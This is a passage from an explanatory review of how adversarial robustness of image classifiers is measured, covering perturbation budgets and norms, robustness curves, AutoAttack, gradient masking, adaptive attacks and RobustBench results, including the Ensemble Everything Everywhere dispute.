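The lead changes at every step, and adding more examples in the same alternating way produces more changes. The theorem uses invented data to prove only that such crossings are possible, so it doesn't show how often real curves cross. Large reversals are also limited in number. When a classifier goes from ten points ahead to ten points behind, its error must rise by at least 20 points, and error cannot exceed 100%, so two classifiers can exchange a ten-point lead at most ten times.

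Testing at one budget can also mislead when developers train for that budget, because training may push the boundaries only just past the tested distance. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues found curves that bend at roughly the training budget, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget. Developers can't see this bend if they test only at that budget.

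### Thirty defences compared in 2026

The rankings of larger and newer networks also change with the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluated 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using 1,000 test images from each. They ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

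Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the budget. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model labelled C19 classifies 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for one labelled C9. At larger budgets C9 is more accurate, and the area under its whole curve of accuracy against budget is slightly larger than C19's.

The ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with another remark in the study. Scionis and colleagues say they observed only one ℓ∞ case in which two models switch order above the reference budget, a pair of ImageNet models with a reference budget of 4/255. That switch moves two models by one place each, so it can't explain why ten models moved by two places or more. Both statements can be true if nearly all the movement happens below 4/255. The study used the reference budget and nine others spread over the range of distances that the attacks found, so presumably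 many of them were smaller than 4/255. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, which can differ a great deal from the ranking at 4/255.

However, the study's own figures suggest there may be more late crossings. At 4/255, model I2 classifies 46.1% of images correctly and I1 45.3%, yet the area under I1's curve is about 12% larger. I1 must therefore be ahead over some range of budgets below or above 4/255. Clean accuracies would help show which, but the study does not tabulate them.

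The number of places a model moves is also a poor measure of how far apart the models are. The three leading ImageNet models score 54.1%, 54.0% and 53.1% at the reference budget, so ten images out of 1,000 separate first place from third. Some of the reported moves may therefore reflect a handful of images. This doesn't apply to C9 and C19, which are more than 11 points apart at the usual budget.

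### Budgets in different norms

For CIFAR-10, the reference budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers* are 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. None of these budgets permits every change that another permits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The table gives the sizes of four possible changes and the budgets that permit them.

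| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Permitted under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8 levels | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ only |
| Every value by 2 levels | 2/255 | 0.43 | 24.1 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
| One value by 127 levels | 127/255 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
| Twelve values by 255 levels | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |

The first change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. In the third row, an attacker uses almost the whole ℓ2 budget on one value and changes it by 16 times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

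If the budget is the same number in every norm, the sets of permitted changes are nested. The largest change to any one value can't exceed the Euclidean length of the whole change, so every perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 is also within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) uses this relation to show that the robust error under ℓ∞ is an upper bound on the robust error under the other norms when the budgets are equal. This bound has little practical use because researchers use very different budgets for different norms.

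Changing only the norm can change which of two models ranks as more robust, even for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Its minimal distance is the absolute value of that score divided by a measure of the weights: their absolute sum for ℓ∞, their Euclidean length for ℓ2 and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 100 weights of 0.1, so both weight vectors have Euclidean length 1. For an image that both classifiers give a score of 1, the minimal distances are as follows.

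| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The classifiers tie under ℓ2, the first is ten times as robust under ℓ∞, and the second is ten times as robust under ℓ1. Small changes to every value do the most harm to a classifier that adds up many weak clues, while a large change to one value does the most harm to a classifier that relies on one strong clue. Risse and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches the curve of a single linear classifier. The curves of two classifiers can stretch by different factors, though, and they give an example in which the curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

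Networks trained against different norms follow a similar pattern. The next table shows where four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in *Adversarial Frontiers* rank by the area under their curves.

| Model | Norm used in training | Rank, ℓ0 | Rank, ℓ1 | Rank, ℓ2 | Rank, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

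Each model ranks first under the norm used in its training. C6, the best under ℓ∞, correctly classifies 66.7% of images at the ℓ∞ reference budget but only 7.8% at the ℓ1 budget. Rankings differ less across norms on ImageNet, where the same five models make up the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and three of them are also the top three under ℓ∞. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, which may be why their rankings agree more.

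Robustness under both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gives some protection under the norms between them, which *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) quantifies. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image exceeds both limits only if it changes at least one value by more than 8/255 and its absolute changes sum to more than 12. The shortest such perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.22, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation within either limit is safe up to that length, which is less than half the usual ℓ2 limit. A linear classifier also withstands every mixture of the permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, which raises the safe ℓ2 length to about 0.61. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) builds on this result with a training method that uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

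### Where the usual budgets came from

Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five reported a few, and five examined a wide range. Budgets for CIFAR-10 such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are fractions of 255 because images store each colour as one of 256 levels, but Risse and colleagues found no stated reason for choosing these particular values. Leaderboards have probably helped to keep them in use. RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built to make evaluations comparable, ranks models by AutoAttack at fixed ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, so results at other budgets can't be compared with its rankings.

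One could instead base the budget on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes in samples of about 10,000 images. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They argue that a classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches this distance, but half the distance is enough, because an image midway between the two is then within the budget of both, and the classifier can give it only one label. For the traffic signs, perfect robust accuracy becomes impossible at about 9/255, just above a budget commonly used for CIFAR-10.

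These distances can show that a budget is too large, but not that it is small enough. Risse and colleagues considered an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 reasonable for MNIST, but a program by Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that budget so that people gave 21% of them a different label. The distances can miss such changes because an altered digit can look like another class to a person without matching any image in the collection.

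### Rotations, colour shifts and unforeseen attacks

Many changes that people barely notice are large in every ℓp norm. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 levels. Researchers therefore set separate limits for these changes, such as a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels.

Training against small changes to each pixel may give little protection against other types of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The model classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an ℓ∞ perturbation and a rotation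 with a shift.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple artificial problem, a classifier cannot withstand both attacks in some pairs. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label of +1 or −1, and many weak features that lean slightly towards the label. A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands small ℓ∞ changes, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the entire permitted change on that feature and reverse it. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the ℓ1 attacker, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift them all at once. No classifier does better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks. The conflict is less extreme for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against both attacks reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either, about five points below the best result possible with separate models.

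With several kinds of attack, the tester must also decide whether to average the robust accuracies or count an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. These rules can rank models differently. Averaged over ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, the ℓ∞-trained model scored 40.0% and a model trained on rotations scored 41.3%. When the model had to classify an image correctly under both, the ℓ∞-trained model scored 8.7% and the rotation-trained model scored 0.0%. Even the stricter rule does not cover attacks that combine methods. The accuracy of a model trained on both kinds of attack fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation.

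*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides three ℓp norms, the attacks included colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortion and changes made through JPEG compression. Another type limited changes by LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's responses to the two images and is meant to match human perception more closely than ℓp norms do. An LPIPS budget therefore depends on which network is used. LPIPS also can't be a perfect guide to which changes leave the class unchanged, because Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself.

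No model had trained on all of these attacks, so the benchmark partly measures resistance to unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a reference network trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The best average score across attacks was 67.76, but when they took each model's lowest score instead, the best was 3.30. The three leaders by lowest score ranked only fourth to sixth by average. Dai and colleagues also found that as networks trained against LPIPS attacks, their average score rose while their lowest score fell.

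A lowest score of 3.30 is very poor, since a classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image would score at least 10 whatever the attacker does. The worst-case ranking therefore compares models that all fail almost completely under some attack in the set. The result also depends on which attacks are included and their maximum strengths, since adding one severe attack can lower every model's score. Once a benchmark is public, its attacks are no longer unforeseen to anyone who trains a new model.

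### Attempts at a single number

A curve contains more information than a single score, but curves that cross don't produce an overall ranking. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce a curve to one number.

In the earlier example, model A is more robust by mean minimal distance (4.0 levels versus 3.2), but model B is more robust by median minimal distance (4 levels versus 3). The mean equals the area under the robustness curve, because each of the n images adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to that image's distance. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half or less.

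The mean gives a lot of weight to images with very large distances. If A's last distance were 30 levels instead of 10, its mean would double to 8.0, although its robust accuracy would be the same at every budget below 10. No perturbation can make the constant "cat" classifier wrong on a picture of a cat, so its mean distance is infinite. Setting a maximum budget removes the problem but requires choosing a budget, which the mean was supposed to avoid. The median isn't affected by extreme distances, but it depends only on where the curve passes one half.

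Both numbers also depend on how well the attacks work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the area under the curve to compare attacks, where a smaller area means a more effective attack. So a small area can come from a weak model or a strong attack. Proven distances remove this uncertainty, but their mean, the average certified radius, still depends on the norm and the test images.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank models without a reference budget. For each test image, they take the largest minimal distance achieved by any model in a fixed set. Together, these distances describe an imaginary best model, the "defence frontier". A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier's. For A and B, with the images in the order given, the frontier distances are 0, 4, 4, 6 and 10, with a mean of 4.8. A's DOI is 4.0/4.8 =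 0.83 and B's is 3.2/4.8 = 0.67.

Every model in a comparison has the same denominator, so the DOI ranks models exactly as the mean distance does. The set of models affects only the size of the scores. If a third model reached a distance of 20 on the last image, the frontier's mean would rise to 6.8 and the scores of A and B would fall to 0.59 and 0.47, though neither model had changed. A DOI of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which models were compared.

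The DOI gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance that any model achieves, instead of using a reference budget. Under ℓ2, C9 scores 60.4% and C19 scores 59.5%, although C19 leads by more than 11 points at a budget of 0.5. Equal weighting is reasonable if large perturbations matter as much as small ones, and Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. The training method in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws budgets from a list and gives extra weight to zero, using a setting that the developer chooses. A score could weight budgets in a similar way, but someone would have to choose the weights.

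Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, were concerned with the choice of test images. Some pictures are hard to classify and lie close to a boundary even for a good classifier, so a test set with many of them lowers the mean distance. The smallest distance in the test set is more fragile still, since it can depend on one image and is zero for any classifier that makes a single mistake on the unchanged images. Giraudon and colleagues therefore divide each image's distance r by a measure of how easy the model finds it, and average the results:

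score = (1/n) Σ rᵢ / g(ℓᵢ), with g(ℓ) = −log(e^ℓ − 1).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the image, −log p, where p is its confidence in the correct class. Substituting this into g gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the correct class, so the distance is divided by 2.2 for an image with confidence 0.9 and by 4.6 for one with confidence 0.99. For logistic regression with two classes, which has a straight boundary, the distance is exactly proportional to g. Every correctly classified image then contributes the same amount, so at a given accuracy the score doesn't depend on which images the tester picked.

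That independence has a drawback, because the model's own confidence sets the weights in the score. Doubling all the parameters of a two-class logistic regression leaves its boundary, answers and minimal distances unchanged, but doubles the log-odds and halves the score. A more confident model can even get a lower score when all its images lie farther from the boundary. With more than two classes, a correct answer can have a confidence below one half, which makes g negative, so the formula as written subtracts that image's contribution. The score may be useful for studying how distance grows with confidence, but it is a poor way to rank models whose confidence differs.

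When one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, none of these summaries is needed to rank them. The model with the lower curve can't score higher on robust accuracy at any budget, on the mean or on the median. Scionis and colleagues found such a pair under ℓ∞, where their attacks put C6 above C9 at every budget. That ranking holds only for ℓ∞. At the ℓ1 reference budget, C9 classifies 40.3% of images correctly and C6 only 7.8%.

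## How far can a score obtained by attacking a model be trusted?

Most published figures for robust accuracy come from running an attack on each test image and counting the images on which it fails. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and that the classifier gets it wrong. But a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

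Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, which gives a robust accuracy of 70%. A second attack fools it on 20 images, ten of which the first attack had missed, so the estimate falls to 60%. More attacks can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. If another classifier scores 65% under the first attack alone, it may look better than the first classifier only because the tester tried fewer attacks.

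The score is an upper limit on the model's robustness only if the attack stays within the rules of the test. A programming error that lets perturbations exceed the allowed size can make the score too low, as happened in 2024 when researchers re-evaluated a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

### Projected gradient descent

Many attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps. PGD needs a loss, a number that is low when the classifier is confident of the correct label and high when it is confidently wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

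xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size.

1. The attack computes the gradient ∇L with respect to the image.
2. It moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and ignores the size of the gradient.
3. The projection Π moves any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255.

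With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a close relative of PGD, with 20 steps of 0.15 times the budget in most white-box tests. At that step size, a pixel value could reach the limit of an 8-level budget in seven steps.

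PGD can miss an adversarial example because it takes too few steps or reaches a point where every small step lowers the loss. Testers therefore often restart it from several random points within the budget. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) complain in *ROBIC* that such settings greatly affect an attack's power and that papers rarely state them. They ran PGD and two other white-box attacks on the same network, choosing the best settings for each image. All three attacks eventually reached the same result, but one needed much less computation. If two attacks are stopped early, a difference between their results may therefore reflect only their speed.

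### When gradients mislead the search

Gradient masking makes PGD attacks fail without making the model more robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as the phenomenon in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, and treats it as a matter of degree.

A developer can easily reproduce one cause by multiplying every score the network produces by 1,000. The car photograph discussed earlier had scores of 2.0 for "car", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.1 for "airplane", which become 2,000, 1,000 and 100. The highest score stays the highest for every image, so the labels and the adversarial examples don't change. But the computer now rounds the confidence in "car" to exactly 1, and the confidence in "truck" and "airplane" is too small for it to represent. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point.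 The tester records a failed attack, though the network is no harder to fool.

*REGroup* (2020) lists three forms of masking: gradients that become very small, gradients that a defence removes, and gradients that it makes noisy. Rounding every pixel to black or white, as in the example from Jacobsen and colleagues, removes the gradient almost everywhere. A classifier that adds random noise to its input may give a different gradient each time, so an attack step that helps in one run may not help in the next.

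An attacker can often work around such obstacles. For the rounding step, the attack can use the real step to compute the classifier's answer and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a random classifier, the attack can average the gradient over many runs.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. Its four attacks need no manual tuning.

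- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss and reduces its own step size when progress stalls.
- **APGD-T** runs the same search towards particular wrong labels, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong label. It repeatedly treats the nearby class boundary as flat and moves towards it.
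- **Square** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it directly.

The basic DLR loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then reverses the sign. Before the multiplication, the ratio for the car is 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53. Afterwards it is 1,000/1,900, which is the same. The multiplication that stopped the cross-entropy attack therefore doesn't change this loss.

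According to Maho and colleagues, RobustBench runs four attacks in sequence, launching the next one on an image only if the previous one failed. An image counts as robust if all four fail.

AutoAttack's combination of attacks can still greatly overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studies models with a small extra network in front of an ordinary classifier. Every part is differentiable, so an attack can compute gradients throughout, yet the models mask their gradients severely. Square and other black-box attacks partly overcame this masking in single models, but not in ensembles that picked among several such models at random. One of these ensembles kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it. AutoAttack worked well against random ensembles of more ordinary models in the same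 study, so randomness alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Defences that failed under attacks designed for them

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *Adversarial vulnerability of randomized ensembles* credits two studies, from 2018 and 2020, with making such attacks standard practice.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that all claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, a count that *MUTEN* (2021) also cites. Attacks that worked around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. A network from the paper that popularised adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10, according to RobustBench.

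Many developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and circumvented all of them. Even an honest developer's own adaptive attack is therefore limited evidence that a defence works. Someone who believes in a defence may stop looking for weaknesses too early, and finding the right attack can take as much ingenuity as designing the defence.

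Some published defences fail even against the standard attacks. RobustBench lists four from 2019 and 2020 that correctly classify between 89% and 94% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images but at most 1.35% under AutoAttack. Two of them appeared at leading conferences.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent dispute shows that an attack-based score can be too high, and that a correction to it can be too low. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that works without adversarial training. The defence makes four versions of each image at different resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives all four to one network. Small additional classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer often leaves these earlier predictions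 intact.

A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. Each class's final score is the median of the resulting values, or the third-highest value if the predictions come from different layers. This prevents one badly fooled predictor from deciding the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw a further advantage: the predictor supplying the chosen score can change as the attacker raises that score. But this also makes gradients less useful to the attacker, since each gradient mainly describes the predictor supplying the score at that moment.

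"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack intended for randomized models. The leading RobustBench entries at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding some adversarial training raised its scores to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records on both datasets.

There were reasons for caution even without a better attack. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 images, which gives a sampling error of about eight points either way. The CIFAR-100 figure came from 512 images, and the table that reports it as 48.16% also lists 40.63% and 37.32% for the two stages of the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the 48.16% as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network. The network adds fresh noise each time, so on this last pass it presumably classified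 correctly some images that it had misclassified during the attack. If a single misclassification counts as a failure, the lower figures are the relevant ones, and 37.32% would not have beaten the existing record.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also based their argument for the defence on how the attacks looked. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce noise, but attacks on their model split a pear into two apples by drawing an edge through it and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They took such pictures as a sign that noise-like adversarial examples were at least much harder to find.

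In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust and that its apparent strength came from gradient masking caused by its randomness and its way of combining predictions. Their adaptive attack seemed to reduce its accuracy almost to zero, but the program contained an error, which Stanislav Fort explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, and the projection kept each round within 8 levels of that starting image instead of the original. When Fort repeated the attack, the largest change from the original grew from 8 levels to about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 over the first four rounds, and it could reach 160 after 20. Zhang and Tramèr, two of the four researchers, acknowledged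 the mistake.

The corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below the published 72% because, according to Fort, the group had attacked a simpler demonstration version. Fort tested a stronger version with an attack that respected the budget and found a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and both are upper limits on robust accuracy. Fort's figure is also far below the original 48%, unless the actual value was well above 20%.

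The failure also weakens the argument from meaningful-looking attacks. The pictures of apples and mountains came from attacks that could change each value by up to 128 levels, 16 times the usual budget. A search with that much room can produce a recognisable picture even if a small, noise-like adversarial example also exists. In the original study, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures by attacking ordinary classifiers with no special defence. They built the perturbation from several resolutions and added noise and small shifts during the search, so a meaningful picture can come from the attack method as well as from the model.

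One of the four failed defences on RobustBench was based on similar reasoning. Its developers trained a network to have gradients that looked more like real images, because adversarially trained networks tend to have such gradients. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.26%.

### What RobustBench fixes and what it leaves out

RobustBench fixes the test images as well as the norm, the budget and the attack. It also publishes many of the models for other researchers to attack. RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. It therefore admits only models for which a standard attack should work reasonably well. These models must have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The second condition excludes random defences such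 as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their results with the RobustBench leaderboard.

As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list under ℓ∞ was still the 2024 classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second entry is the same classifier with an added operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an APGD attack with BPDA, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Attacks of this kind also lowered the scores of two other networks with MeanSparse, one of them on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

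| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 entry | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, leading entry | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to improve all three networks, but under the adapted attack each modified network scores lower than its original. This also casts doubt on a small gain reported on ImageNet in June 2024, when MeanSparse reached a record AutoAttack accuracy of 59.64%, compared with 59.56% for the previous best model. The difference is four of the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses.

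For 94 of the 99 rows on the CIFAR-10 list, AutoAttack's figure is within 0.2 points of the lowest known one. This may not be strong support for AutoAttack, because for many of these models perhaps nobody has published a serious adaptive attack. Four of the other five rows differ by more than two points. The largest gap among the high scorers belongs to a network with a component based on differential equations. It scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the tests include adversarial examples made for the model it was built from. The lower score moves it from near the top of the list to 16th place.

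### How good are the attacks themselves?

Two testers can also get different scores from supposedly the same attack. AttackBench, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises, compares 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It limits every attack to the same total number of network runs and gradient computations, because an attack that restarts many times or searches for good settings would otherwise have an advantage. It also keeps the best perturbation an attack finds, whereas many libraries return the last one even if an earlier one was smaller.

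The benchmark scores each attack by its "optimality", which compares the attack's robustness curve with a curve built from the best result that any attack achieves on each image. Suppose attack P finds adversarial examples at distances of 2 and 6 levels on two images, and attack Q finds them at 4 and 4. Both have a mean distance of 4. The best known distances are 2 and 4, with a mean of 3, because each attack misses a closer example that the other finds. The optimality score converts the area between an attack's curve and the best known curve into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the attack matches the best result at every budget. The benchmark ranks the attacks by their average score over all the networks.

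Implementations of the same attack performed very differently. APGD, the basis of two parts of AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library but only 26% in the ART library. *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker version would report higher robustness for the same model. Some other implementations crashed under certain conditions or mishandled the numbering of the labels.

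APGD was among the most effective attacks overall, along with σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. But an optimality near 1 means only that no other attack in the benchmark did much better. If a model's gradients make all of these attacks less effective, the best known curve will also be too high, and every attack's optimality will be overestimated. AttackBench is therefore more reliable for identifying poor attacks than for showing that an attack is good enough.

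A robustness score also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Maho and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models with one white-box and one black-box attack, and measured the average pixel change needed to halve each model's accuracy. The black-box attack needed about 20 times as much change on average. The two attacks also ranked models differently. SEResNeXt50, a newer network, looked more than twice as robust as the early network AlexNet under the black-box attack, needing a change of 5.01 levels compared with 2.17. Under the white-box attack it looked less robust, needing 0.12 compared with 0.19. A black-box score is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness, since a white-box attacker can use either kind of attack.

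Maho and colleagues point out another error that makes attacks look stronger than they are. Most attacks produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, and a perturbation may no longer fool the classifier after rounding. A tester who wants to model an attacker with access only to image files should therefore check the rounded image.

### Standard attacks and adapted ones

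A standard set of attacks tests every model in the same way with a manageable amount of computation. It can quickly expose a weak defence and is reasonably informative for comparing models of similar design, such as adversarially trained networks without unusual components. But the attacks aren't equally effective against every model. The MeanSparse results show that a modest change to a network can weaken the attack more than it strengthens the network. The rankings in the 2026 study of 30 defences therefore depend partly on how well AutoAttack works on each model.

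An adaptive attack usually gives a tighter estimate of one model's robustness, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and the time available. Comparing a model that experts have attacked for months with one they have ignored would therefore favour the ignored model. Reporting both a standard score and the lowest known score, as RobustBench does where it can, reduces this problem. The standard score shows how models perform under the same attacks, and the lowest known score is the better estimate of what each can withstand.

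Several checks can make a score more credible, though each leaves something open.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget until any image is allowed | An attack that fails when success should be easy | Masking that matters only at small budgets |
| Add steps and restarts until the score stops falling | A search that stopped too early | A search that always goes in the wrong direction |
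| Use several losses and an attack without gradients | Masking that affects one kind of search | Defences that hinder all of them |
| Recheck each altered image against the original | Perturbations outside the budget | Adversarial examples that the attack missed |
| Have outsiders design an attack with full access | Weaknesses particular to the defence | Better attacks that nobody has thought of yet |

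A simple first check is to run the attack with a budget so large that it should always succeed. With an ℓ∞ budget of 255 levels, an attacker may replace the picture with any other, so robust accuracy should be zero for any classifier that can give more than one answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for reading ballots, describes a small network that still had an accuracy of 16% under one such attack. The researchers concluded that its gradients were masked and worked on improving APGD, instead of reporting the network as robust.

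The third check is weaker than developers sometimes assume. *REGroup* cites good results against three gradient-free attacks as evidence that its defence does not mask gradients. But the random combinations in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* also resisted gradient-free attacks, and an adaptive attack still defeated them. Such results are better evidence when the gradient-free attack does clearly worse than PGD on the same model, since this at least suggests that the gradients are helping PGD.

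The most credible scores come from models that are simple to attack, have public code and weights, and have kept roughly the same score after outsiders tried to lower it. Public code also lets others check the attack. Fort found the error in the re-evaluation once he had access to the program. Even a credible score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and only a proof, such as a certified radius, can give a lower limit. For a comparison of two models, the gap between their scores should be large relative to how far adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of similar models. A lead of 0.08 points on ImageNet is too small, but the gap between 73.71% for the leading CIFAR-10 network and zero for an ordinary one is clearly large enough.

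## Should robustness be measured by the worst change, a typical change or a proven bound?

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one perturbation within the budget fools the classifier, however unlikely that perturbation is to arise by chance. A developer worried about sensor noise may care more about how often random perturbations cause errors. A buyer who doesn't trust attacks to find every failure may want proof that no perturbation of a given size can fool the classifier. A model can do very well by one of these standards and very badly by another.

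### Chosen and random perturbations

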